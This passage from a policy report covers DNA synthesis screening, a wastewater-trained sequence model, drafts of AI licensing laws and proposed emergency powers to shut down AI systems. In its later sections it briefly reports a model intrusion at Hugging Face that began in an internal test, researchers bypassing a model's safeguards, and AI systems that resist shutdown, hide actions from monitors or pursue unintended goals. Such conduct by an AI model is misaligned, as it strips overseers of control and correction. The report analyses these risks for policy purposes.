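The same people tested the updated tools again in 2026, this time on short pieces of the redesigned genes. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, scored the tools by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which takes account of both misses and false alarms:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

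Here TP is the number of dangerous sequences flagged, TN the number of harmless ones cleared, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. A perfect tool scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0.

Without any changes, two of the four tools reliably recognised pieces of DNA as short as 50 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code). The third missed too many pieces and the fourth raised too many false alarms, though newer versions of both did better. Scores at 50 nucleotides still ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8, so a DNA company's protection depends a good deal on which tool it buys.

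Laboratory work cited by Wittmann and colleagues is also reassuring. Researchers made redesigned versions of harmless proteins, and the results suggest that the design tools they tested may not be good enough to produce a protein that both works and evades the updated software. But Wittmann and colleagues expect this kind of screening to become less effective as design tools improve. A database of known threats is little help against a protein that resembles none of them. Software that predicts what a sequence does would address this, and *Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) argues for it, but as of July 2026 no version was ready for use. Such a prediction may not be possible for very short pieces of DNA, in which case screeners would have to rely on the rest of the order and on what they know about the customer.

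Some parts of a DNA screening system therefore go out of date sooner than others. The entries for natural pathogens stay useful for years, because a known virus's genome will look much the same in a decade, but the ability to recognise redesigned proteins lasts only until somebody releases a much better design tool. It may then fail abruptly, as the video detectors did.

Defenders have more time to respond to a dangerous DNA order than to a forged video. The video causes harm as soon as people believe it, but someone who obtains the DNA for a redesigned toxin still has to produce the protein, which may do nothing. Probing DNA screening is also riskier than repeatedly running a forged clip through a public detector, because a customer who keeps submitting suspicious orders may attract the attention of the police.

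Redesigned toxins are harder to label than videos. An analyst can often trace a video to its source, but nobody can be sure that a redesigned toxin is poisonous without making it, which no responsible laboratory wants to do. The 97% figure therefore relies on a computer's prediction of which variants would still work.

### What can be ready for the next update

The next response should be faster with a group whose members already trust each other, a shared test set, and a way to distribute fixes.

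The group has stayed together so far, and all twelve contributors to the 2025 project co-wrote the 2026 follow-up with one newcomer. But it depends on a few people whose employers could reassign them at any time. Signed confidentiality terms, a deputy at each organisation and a rule for admitting new members would make the group more likely to last. If twelve specialists each spent one week a quarter testing the screening tools against the newest design software, their time would cost $240,000 a year at the $5,000 a week assumed earlier for engineers.

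IBBIS holds the test set. Researchers who want it must give their identity, affiliation and purpose, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. The most hazardous data and code are in more restricted tiers. The arrangement also provides for a successor if IBBIS closes. Microsoft funded it with an endowment meant to last indefinitely, which suits a reserve because nobody has to defend the budget when the threat seems remote. But the endowment covers only storing and sharing the existing material, so somebody else will have to pay for new variants as design tools improve. Without them, the test set will give false assurance, just as an old collection of deepfakes would.

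Distribution is the easiest of the three to keep ready, because one software developer can serve many DNA companies. Horvitz imagined fixes arriving in the background, as they do for Windows. Companies still have to install them. The new US rules described below give NIST some influence over that, because they require suppliers to use screening software that NIST has verified. The same requirement could slow an urgent fix if NIST had to verify every new version from scratch. It would be sensible to write an emergency procedure while NIST is still drafting its standards.

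So far the companies and Microsoft have borne much of the cost. In its summary of the study, IDT quotes a call for governments to fund research and regular assessments of AI's abilities. Government funding seems fair, since most of the benefit goes to people who don't order genes.

### US screening law

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes American policy as a series of reactions. Scientists built poliovirus from chemicals in 2002, and private developers then wrote screening software that DNA companies could use voluntarily. In April 2024 the White House made screening a condition of federal research money, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. A year later an executive order required agencies to revise or replace those rules.

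The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, sets out the main requirements, which take full effect in October 2027:

- Anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers.
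- Those suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, and keep records for at least eight years.
- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use.
- NIST writes the standards, maintains the list of dangerous sequences and attacks the screening systems to test them.
- Violators can lose their funding at once and remain ineligible for up to five years.

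The policy does not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money. A later president can change it, and NIST has to do its part only if funds are available. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting in *Science*, quotes several specialists who welcome the rules but see gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT considers some key wording vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that many benchtop machines are already in use, and that the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to take them back.

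Closing the largest gap requires a law. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, introduced by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would require every company that sells synthetic DNA to US customers to screen orders, with audits and adversarial tests (AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*). In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). NTI wants Congress to combine the bipartisan bills now before the House and Senate, and to have the Commerce Department issue rules within a year and review them every two years.

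Legislators have no reason to wait for a trigger before passing a screening law. The threat already exists, honest customers would lose little, and careful manufacturers want their competitors to face the same costs. Leaving the technical tests to NIST should also help the law last, because the tests can be updated as design tools change while the duty to screen stays in place.

Screening would still help if it covered only some providers, but IFP estimates that roughly 80% of commercial providers have to screen before the risk falls meaningfully. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) sets a goal for 2030 of more than 80% of providers screening, and another of 90% of providers recognising dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% screened and nine-tenths of those recognised a particular dangerous order, a provider chosen at random would have a 72% chance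 of catching it. The chance would be zero if an attacker knew which providers did not screen and ordered from one of them. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies and disclosures to leave attackers uncertain about which providers screen.

Many of those providers are abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that even without a treaty they may adopt American standards to keep their American customers. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are pursuing their own measures.

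### Models trained on wastewater

Screening cannot stop a pathogen that emerges naturally or that someone makes without ordering suspicious DNA. Health agencies would have to detect it as it spreads. They can look for it in wastewater with metagenomic sequencing, which reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample instead of testing for one known virus.

METAGENE-1 (Liu, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2025) is a 7-billion-parameter AI model trained on more than 1.5 trillion base pairs (paired letters of DNA) from sewage, collected over six months in several US cities. It learned as a language model does, by predicting the next piece of each sequence. Standard software could not identify 41% of the fragments and attributed only 2% to viruses, and most of the rest were bacterial. Because the model trained on all of these fragments, it has learned some of the patterns found in ordinary sewage.

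Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to separate fragments of human-infecting viruses from everything else. They used four data sets, each with 1,600 training examples and 2,000 test examples, from sequencing runs not used in the model's earlier training. METAGENE-1 had an average MCC of 0.93, compared with 0.88 for the best rival model. With classes of equal size and evenly split errors, a score of 0.93 would mean misclassifying about 3.5% of fragments. The four scores ranged from 0.91 to 0.95 although the runs differed in place, date or laboratory method, which is a mildly encouraging sign that the model can tolerate drift.

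An error rate of 3.5% is far too high for the model to serve as an alarm. If one fragment in a million came from a human-infecting virus, then in a billion fragments the model would find 965 of the 1,000 viral ones and raise about 35 million false alarms. It could still serve as a first filter, after which analysts would look for sequences that become more common from week to week.

The test also provides little evidence about detecting new pathogens. Liu and colleagues labelled a fragment as viral if existing software matched it to a known virus, so the model was learning to reproduce a database search. In a separate test, they flagged any fragment that the model predicted poorly. This distinguished sewage from human, mouse and random sequences with F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.94, but a mouse gene in a sewage sample is much easier to detect than a virus closely related to harmless ones.

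Fine-tuning for a particular new pathogen would be quick. A virus with a genome of 30,000 letters yields nearly 30,000 overlapping fragments of 150 letters, more than enough for a training set of the size Liu and colleagues used, and the model fits on one H100 chip. But fine-tuning requires the pathogen's genome, and anyone who has the genome can search the sewage data for it directly, without AI. A pre-trained model is therefore most useful without fine-tuning, in the weeks before anyone has the genome.

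The trained model is also cheap to replace. Liu and colleagues used 32 H100 chips at 40% of their maximum speed. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the main training run would take about two weeks and cost around $55,000 at $5 per chip-hour. Collecting the samples took longer, at six months. Anyone who keeps collecting and sequencing sewage can retrain a model when a better design appears, and can search the archived sequences for earlier traces of a pathogen once its genome is known.

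The Nucleic Acid Observatory, which monitors wastewater for new pathogens, collected the data for METAGENE-1, and one of its staff is a co-author. However, the published results are benchmark scores. A trial in a working surveillance programme that counted false alarms over several months would be much better evidence.

### What early warning is worth

Fist and colleagues propose that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention spend $80 million a year on an early-warning system that would add metagenomic sequencing to the existing monitoring of travellers, wastewater and patients. Like provenance signing, this system cannot be held in reserve, because analysts need months of ordinary samples to recognise an unusual one. If the yearly chance of a threat is 10%, as in the earlier illustration, the system would pay for itself if it averted $800 million of loss per threat. A serious pandemic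 costs many times that, so even a small improvement in the response would cover the system's cost.

The benefit of an earlier warning depends on how people respond. If infections double every three days, a warning two weeks earlier lets the response begin with about one twenty-fifth as many cases. If nobody acts during those two weeks, that advantage is lost. The Bundibugyo outbreak showed that a matching vaccine can still be unavailable months after a warning.

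Gronvall similarly calls DNA screening one tool among many. She would put more money into vaccines and hospital readiness, which help whether a pandemic is natural or deliberate. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) treat detection as one part of a defence that also includes prevention, attribution, readiness and response. Fist and colleagues argue that AI makes this broader defence more urgent, because it can supply the knowledge that attackers mainly lack much faster than the factories and equipment that defenders mainly lack. They want Congress to fund stockpiles of respirators and medicines and to keep spare manufacturing capacity ready.

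Detection has some value on its own. Even without any new medicine, officials can trace contacts and advise people to stay at home, and vaccine developers can start as soon as they have a genome. But early warning is much more useful with a stock of respirators, because a good respirator filters out particles whatever virus they carry.

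## Licensing rules drafted before they are needed

A licensing regime forbids companies to train, keep or release certain AI models without official permission. Unlike DNA screening, licensing would delay honest developers and cost them money at every release, so a government that is unsure of the danger has more reason to write the rules now and hold them in reserve. California's current law on frontier models requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but they do not have to wait for approval.

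The drafters of a licensing law have to decide which developers and models it covers, usually by the computing used in training or the money spent. They have to say what an applicant must show, such as results from tests of the model's hacking ability, or security good enough to prevent theft of its weights. They must also name the official or panel that decides, and set a deadline for the decision. An overworked agency will miss some deadlines, so the law needs to say whether a company may release its model while it waits for a decision. A company that is refused a licence also needs somewhere to appeal.

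### A complete draft from 2024

In April 2024, the Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group in Washington, published the complete text of a model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. The group hoped that congressional offices would use part or all of it (*Model Legislation*, 2024). The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, went through the bill section by section in *RTFB*.

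The bill would create a new agency under a head whom the Senate confirms. It sorts models into four tiers, partly by the number of operations (single additions or multiplications) in the final training run:

| Level of concern | Initial test | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Fewer than 10²⁴ operations | Nothing |
| Medium | At least 10²⁴ operations | Register the training plan, test monthly, and stop and report if the model scores 80% on any listed benchmark |
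| High | A capability that could pose major security risks, or abilities at or near the frontier | Obtain permits |
| Extremely high | For the agency to define within 12 months | Meet deployment rules due within 30 months |

A high-concern model needs separate permits for acquiring its hardware, training it, possessing its weights and deploying it. Each permit covers one set of machines, one model or one group of users, and a substantial change requires a new application. Makers of narrow tools, such as those for weather forecasting or fraud detection, could use a form shorter than two pages.

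An applicant for a training permit has to predict what the model will be able to do, explain why that is safe, and have a plan for halting if the prediction is wrong. For deployment, it has to give evidence that the model behaves as intended under plausible conditions, and show how it would monitor the model. The agency scores each application, partly on the applicant's resources and reputation, but the bill sets no pass mark.

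Three randomly chosen officials, called AI Judges in the bill, decide licence applications within 60 days with help from private technical evaluators. A company can appeal to a standing board, which may reconsider the case from scratch, and then to the courts. This seems backwards to thezvi, because the company gets several attempts at approval when the worst mistake would be to approve a dangerous model.

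The 60-day limit looks optimistic. If five developers each produce six substantially new models a year, and each model needs three permits besides the one for hardware, the agency must make 90 decisions a year. A panel that spends the full 60 days on each case decides six a year, so the agency would need 15 panels, or 45 judges. The bill also bars senior staff who have worked at a frontier developer in the previous three years, which excludes many of the people who know the subject best.

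### What has aged in the draft

The compute figure was low from the start. On Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their maximum speed, at the earlier price of $5 per chip-hour, 10²⁴ operations cost about $3.5 million. Many companies and some universities can now afford that. The benchmark trigger is also out of date, because leading models now score above 80% on most of the general tests that were in use in early 2024.

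The exemption for existing systems may now be the act's most outdated provision. If it covers every system that exists when the act takes effect, each month of delay exempts more models. If the act passed unchanged in December 2026, it could exempt Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too good at hacking to release.

The procedure has lasted better, since separate permits for training and deployment, conflict-of-interest rules, whistleblower protections and a route of appeal make as much sense now as they did in 2024.

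After a year, the Center for AI Policy (2025) revised the text as the Responsible AI Act of 2025. The new version exempted developers who spend less than $1 billion on training, and required independent auditors to confirm a model's safeguards before a new federal office could issue a deployment permit. On the cost assumptions above, $1 billion buys nearly 3 × 10²⁶ operations, almost 300 times the old figure for medium concern. The organisation then closed (Center for AI Policy, *AI Policy Weekly #77*), so nobody is responsible for a third version.

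Upkeep would not cost much. If two lawyers and a technical specialist each cost $5,000 a week, the rate assumed earlier for engineers, six months of drafting would cost $390,000 and four weeks of revision a year would cost $60,000. It would be safer to have the text maintained by a body with permanent staff, such as a legislature's drafting office, than by a campaign group that depends on donors.

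### Why old drafts become crisis laws

The argument for drafting early is that legislators in a crisis use whatever text is ready. The economist Milton Friedman wrote in 1982 that what governments do in a crisis depends on "the ideas that are lying around". The political scientist John Kingdon argued that policy changes when a recognised problem, a worked-out proposal and a favourable political mood coincide, and that these opportunities are brief.

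Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 is a good test of drafting laws before they are needed. In October 2016 the British government rehearsed a severe influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. One lesson was that ministers might need to relax various laws in the worst case, and officials then drafted a Pandemic Influenza Bill. When COVID-19 arrived, they adapted that draft into the Coronavirus Bill. The government introduced it on 19 March 2020, the House of Commons passed it in one day, and it became law on 25 March.

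The act has 102 sections and 29 schedules, and the bill appeared only seven weeks after Britain confirmed its first cases. Officials could hardly have written and agreed it all from scratch in that time, though there is no good estimate of how many weeks the existing draft saved. The draft was most useful for routine administrative changes, such as letting retired nurses return to work and courts hear more cases by video.

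But the draft had been written for influenza, and the planners had expected to cope with mass illness more than to stop it spreading. Ministers imposed England's stay-at-home rules through regulations under a 1984 public health act. They never brought the new act's looser rules for detaining mental health patients into force in England. The Crown Prosecution Service reviewed the first 44 charges under the police powers over "potentially infectious" people and found that every one was wrong.

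Legislators already build AI laws from older texts. After Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, a working group wrote a report, and SB 53 put its recommendations into law in what the California Assembly's analysis calls a much narrower form. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* suggests that borrowing from state laws could speed up a federal one. So far, legislators have borrowed the transparency rules but not licensing. The Center for AI Policy's text was public throughout the events of June 2026 but had no visible effect on them.

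### Licensing without a licensing law

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to thirty days before release, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created one anyway without statutory authority.

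Ten days later the Commerce Department achieved something similar using export controls instead, which led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 until 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone. It probably did so because, under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen can count as an export even inside the United States, and a public chatbot cannot easily check nationality.

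At the government's request, OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

Analysts with opposing politics call this licensing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the president, argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step does. According to the paper, the government now decides which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation,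 reaches the same conclusion. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst kind of licensing because it is arbitrary and applied after the fact.

The administration maintains that companies take part voluntarily and, as Axios' *AI+ Government* notes, that AI should not be regulated. It also faced a real danger from what the Mythos models could do. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The secrecy is harder to defend. The government reportedly finished its "voluntary framework" in early August without publishing it, and The Information reported in November that the government was still withholding information about it.

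Export controls are a poor substitute for a licensing law because Congress has exempted most export decisions from the ordinary rules on public consultation and court review. A company can still argue that a decision was unconstitutional, but it has no clear standard to meet and no deadline by which to expect a decision. A licensing law drafted in advance could have provided both, but only if Congress had already passed it. An administration that does not want such a law can ignore the draft and use its existing powers. This is an argument for enacting the kind of conditional rule that Winter and Bullock recommend.

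### The drafts now in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June for public comment before formal introduction (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026). On 23 July they introduced one part of it as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*), numbered H.R. 9925 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*).

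Neither text appears to have advanced since. On 16 September, Brett Guthrie, chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, declined to say when his committee would vote on a bipartisan AI bill, presumably one of these, and said it might not be until next year (Mark (2026), in *No AI regulation until next year*). A day later, Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, though its sponsors can reintroduce the same text.

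The FRONTIER Act would not license models. It would have the Commerce Department license private verifiers, who check the largest developers, and would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model in an emergency. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, gives the checking to government examiners instead. The table compares both with what happened in June:

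| | Practice in June 2026 | FRONTIER Act | ARI blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | No public criteria | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for those that spend $1 billion or $10 billion on AI over three years | Developers of models at or above 10²⁶ operations that spend $100 million a year on training |
| What they must show | No public standard | A safety plan with yearly audits; for the largest, that benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | A safety plan that meets federal minimum standards |
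| Who decides | The administration | The Commerce Department, advised by the verifiers | A federal regulator |
| Deadline | No public deadline for a decision | No approval needed before an ordinary release | No approval needed before an ordinary release |
| Appeal | Very limited for export controls | A hearing, then federal courts, against emergency orders | A court must approve any emergency order that lasts beyond 72 hours |

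The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives officials 180 days to write the main regulations, after public consultation, and gives developers at least a year to publish their safety plans. Even if Congress passed it within a week of a disaster, most of its effect would still be months away. Officials could shorten this delay by drafting the regulations alongside the bill and recruiting the verifiers early.

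### How compute thresholds age

Most drafts decide who is covered by counting training operations, because a developer knows the number before training ends and does not need to test the model first. The costs in this table use the same chip speed and price as before:

| Text | Threshold | Approximate computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| President Biden's executive order, 2023 | 10²⁶ operations | $350 million |
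| Center for AI Policy bill, 2024 (medium concern) | 10²⁴ | $3.5 million |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ | $35 million |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶ | $350 million |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | 10²⁶ | $350 million |

President Biden's computing threshold lapsed after 15 months because his successor revoked the order, not because technology had changed. The other thresholds become less accurate over time, since a fixed number covers more ordinary models as developers spend more on computing and misses capable ones as training methods improve.

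Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At a halving every eight months, a developer in December 2026 would need 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, at a cost of about $13 million, to match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in October 2023. The estimate is based on models up to 2023, so the current rate may differ.

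By the usual estimate, the main training run for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Meta had used more than ten times as many, 3.8 × 10²⁵, for Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier. DeepSeek-V3 was well below the EU's compute threshold and Llama was well above it, yet DeepSeek reported that its model did better on most benchmarks.

Training compute also doesn't measure capability gained after training. Many models now do better on hard problems if they reason for longer before answering, and that computing happens during use. The FRONTIER Act closes part of the gap by counting later fine-tuning and other substantial modifications towards the 10²⁶ threshold.

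The threshold of 10²⁶ operations still helps identify the few companies most likely to produce something new and dangerous, because, as ARI observes, only the largest training runs reach it today. It works much less well for controlling existing dangers, because developing the same abilities takes less computation every year.

### Tests that do not exist yet

The obvious alternative is for the rules to cover models based on what they can do, which requires agreed tests. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examines this problem by going provision by provision through the federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026.

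OpenAI's framework would require CAISI, the government's model-testing office, to evaluate the most capable models before release. Khan objects that the framework depends on measuring things for which no agreed method exists, including loss of control and how far AI is speeding up its own development. Even tests for hacking and weapons knowledge lack an accepted standard. The framework never defines "severe risk", though its rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term. It leaves CAISI to develop the missing methods later, together with the companies whose models it will test.

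Khan also points out that a law can cancel state rules on the day it passes, but a working test takes years to build. If Congress cancels the state rules before the test is ready, nobody enforces anything in between. The draft Great American AI Act would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act also blocks new state duties in the areas it covers.

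In OpenAI's version, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. That default makes the problem worse, because the requirement would be weakest when CAISI had the most work. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission.

Khan criticises one company's proposal, but part of the criticism applies more widely. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. Nobody can estimate the chance that a new model will contribute to more than 50 deaths precisely enough to make that comparison, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions.

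Drafting rules is still worthwhile, but this changes what to prepare first. Tests of hacking ability are the most advanced, since government institutes already track the length of the tasks that models can finish. CAISI could publish its methods and try them on current models without a new law, and the results would be useful under whichever regime Congress chose. Khan thinks the main constraint would be expert staff rather than computing power.

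### Fixed numbers, delegated definitions and expiry dates

A number in a statute is clear from the first day, but only the legislature can change it. If officials write the definition instead, they can update it, but they need time to agree on one. Khan's example is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which after four years still had no settled definition of the incidents that companies must report. Officials who can revise a definition at any time are also open to pressure from the companies that know most about it.

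A starting number that officials can later change avoids the initial delay. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, the European Commission can move the 10²⁵ figure and can add a model below it that has comparable capabilities or impact. The FRONTIER Act has a weaker version, in which officials review the threshold every two years but may only raise it. They could exempt harmless models but not cover a dangerous one that took less compute. The same clause requires them to set the number so that it covers the models that present catastrophic risk, which may be impossible if the number can only go up. ARI would let the regulator adjust the figure as it becomes less reliable, then replace it with a definition based on capabilities.

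An expiry date limits how long a government can hold a power. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act were set to expire after two years, and members of Parliament secured a vote every six months on whether to keep them. ARI's whole scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. An expiry date that distant would not keep a threshold current, because by the Epoch estimate the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about 23 in three years and more than 11,000 in nine.

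A licensing law drafted in advance should probably put every number in a separate schedule that its owner revises each year. Legislators could then pass the procedure as written and check only the schedule. The act itself should let officials raise or lower the numbers, with published reasons.

### Misuse, incumbents and haste

Having licensing rules already drafted may tempt a government to use them. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions, including over what a model may say. The 2024 bill is open to this criticism because it counts an applicant's reputation towards a permit, and thezvi worries that officials could use such discretion to shut out newcomers or a disfavoured owner such as Elon Musk. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an unconstitutional "prior restraint",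 meaning a ban on speech before it happens. Courts have not settled how far the doctrine against prior restraint protects AI models. If they applied it to licensing, the draft rules would lose most of their value.

The usual safeguard is judicial review. ARI's proposal for a residual emergency authority, meant for dangers that existing standards do not cover, has the tightest limits. Only senior officials named in the statute could issue an order. It would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, and the order would also lapse if the court failed to rule within a fixed period. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government must justify an emergency order at a hearing if the developer requests one, and the developer can then go to court (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section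 Summary*, 2026).

These safeguards are much stronger than anything Anthropic had in June. But judges often defer to the government on national security, and a company may prefer to comply quietly, as OpenAI did. The safeguards also do little good if officials can use an older power that has none. The FRONTIER Act therefore makes its own procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An official could still give a different reason, so the Center for American Progress wants disclosure and court review whatever power the government uses.

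AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues that licensing tends to harden into protection for established companies. High thresholds partly address this objection. A company that has just spent $350 million on computing can afford legal help, and the FRONTIER Act reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue over three years. The objection is stronger for open-weight models. Their developers cannot trace users, prevent modification or recall a copy, so thezvi concludes that they would fail most of the 2024 bill's deployment criteria. A licence on those terms would in practice ban the most capable open models, including successors to the one that Hugging Face's staff used to investigate a break-in at the company.

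RANE warns that the June restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their models abroad. If those competitors are about eight months behind, delaying a release for a 60-day review would shorten the American lead in released products by a quarter. The lead in research would shrink less, because developers keep working during the review.

Early drafting can do more about haste than about the other objections, but a prepared text speeds up a vote whether or not anyone has read it properly. The British government had kept its influenza bill private, so members of Parliament had four days between seeing the text and voting on it. The USA PATRIOT Act, passed about six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, included surveillance powers that the Justice Department had sought for years.

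Publishing the draft early gives critics time to find its faults. After the Center for AI Policy published its draft, readers disagreed about how long the emergency powers in it would last. One critic said six months, and the group's director replied that they would lapse after two without the president's approval (Green-Lowe, in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*). It is much better to have that argument before an emergency. The FRONTIER Act would also benefit from early scrutiny. Its definitions are numbered, but the clause that lets officials change the thresholds refers to those definitions by letter, apparently a leftover from an earlier version. A court would probably work out what Congress meant, and the sponsors can correct the error if they have to reintroduce the bill in January.

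## Legal powers to shut down an AI system in an emergency

Licensing rules apply before a model is released, but a model can turn out to be dangerous once it is running, and a government may then need the power to order its shutdown. This power is well suited to being held in reserve because it imposes little burden until a government uses it.

The United States had no purpose-built legal power to shut down an AI system in an emergency in June 2026, when it used export controls against two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic then withdrew both models from all its customers. NEPIC, an industry association, points out that British users lost access without warning.

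### From the finding to the appeal

A typical shutdown power lets an official order a company to shut down one customer's account, a model or a whole data centre if the official finds that a specified event has happened or is about to happen. The company carries out the order and the government checks the result. Courts usually review the order afterwards, because a dangerous system could do a lot of harm before they ruled.

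Three proposals from 2026 would create a legal power to shut down an AI system in an emergency. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. It would give the power to the Department of Homeland Security. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes the British proposal, an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, from the AI risk management website Bureau of AI, summarises recommendations that California's governor published on 18 November.

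| | US House bill | UK amendment | California recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding required | A "covered incident" has occurred | An AI system poses a catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security | An emergency, with no definition yet |
| Who decides | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | The Secretary of State | For the legislature to settle |
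| What the order can do | Stop a model, or cut off some or all of its users | Shut down an AI system or a whole data centre | Shut down a system immediately |
| Preparation required | Developers keep the technical ability to stop their models | Data centres install shutdown equipment and hold regular exercises | Developers have verified containment procedures |
| Review | Reconsideration by the Secretary, then a federal appeals court | The High Court | For the legislature to settle |
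| Status | Not enacted; lapses on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it | Opposed by the government | The governor-elect plans to work on it with the legislature from January |

The US bill has the most detailed procedure. A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where it can, and confirm that it has complied. Homeland Security then verifies this through an audit or inspection. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and the Secretary has five days to answer, but the order stays in force throughout.

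Disobeying an order carries a fine of up to $20 million a day. That may not deter the largest developers, since a company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day. The government must also hold a hearing before imposing the fine, although it can ask a court to intervene sooner.

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, Lawfare, 2026) argues that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who can order a shutdown, what it would turn off, and when it is justified. The US and British proposals do name an official, but they address the other two questions less clearly.

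### When an order would be justified

The US bill lists four kinds of covered incident. In the first three, an AI system interferes with an instruction to shut it down, hides its abilities or actions from its monitors, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. In the fourth, it does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage.

Neither of the incidents the sponsors cite clearly meets this standard. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026) says that the bill addresses both the intrusion at Hugging Face and the hacking abilities of Anthropic's models. But the intrusion began during an internal test at OpenAI, and the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The government could argue that a model inside another company's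 network has left the test. The bill supports that argument by defining red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, but it does not define "other structured testing".

In Anthropic's case, Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). But the model had not escaped human control or caused damage on the scale the bill requires. When someone deliberately misuses a model, the bill generally allows an order only after the harm has occurred.

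The clause on unintended goals is too broad. AI agents often take shortcuts that their developers did not intend, so an official who read the clause literally could find a covered incident in almost any popular model. The response must be proportionate, but the Secretary has discretion to judge whether a covered incident has occurred.

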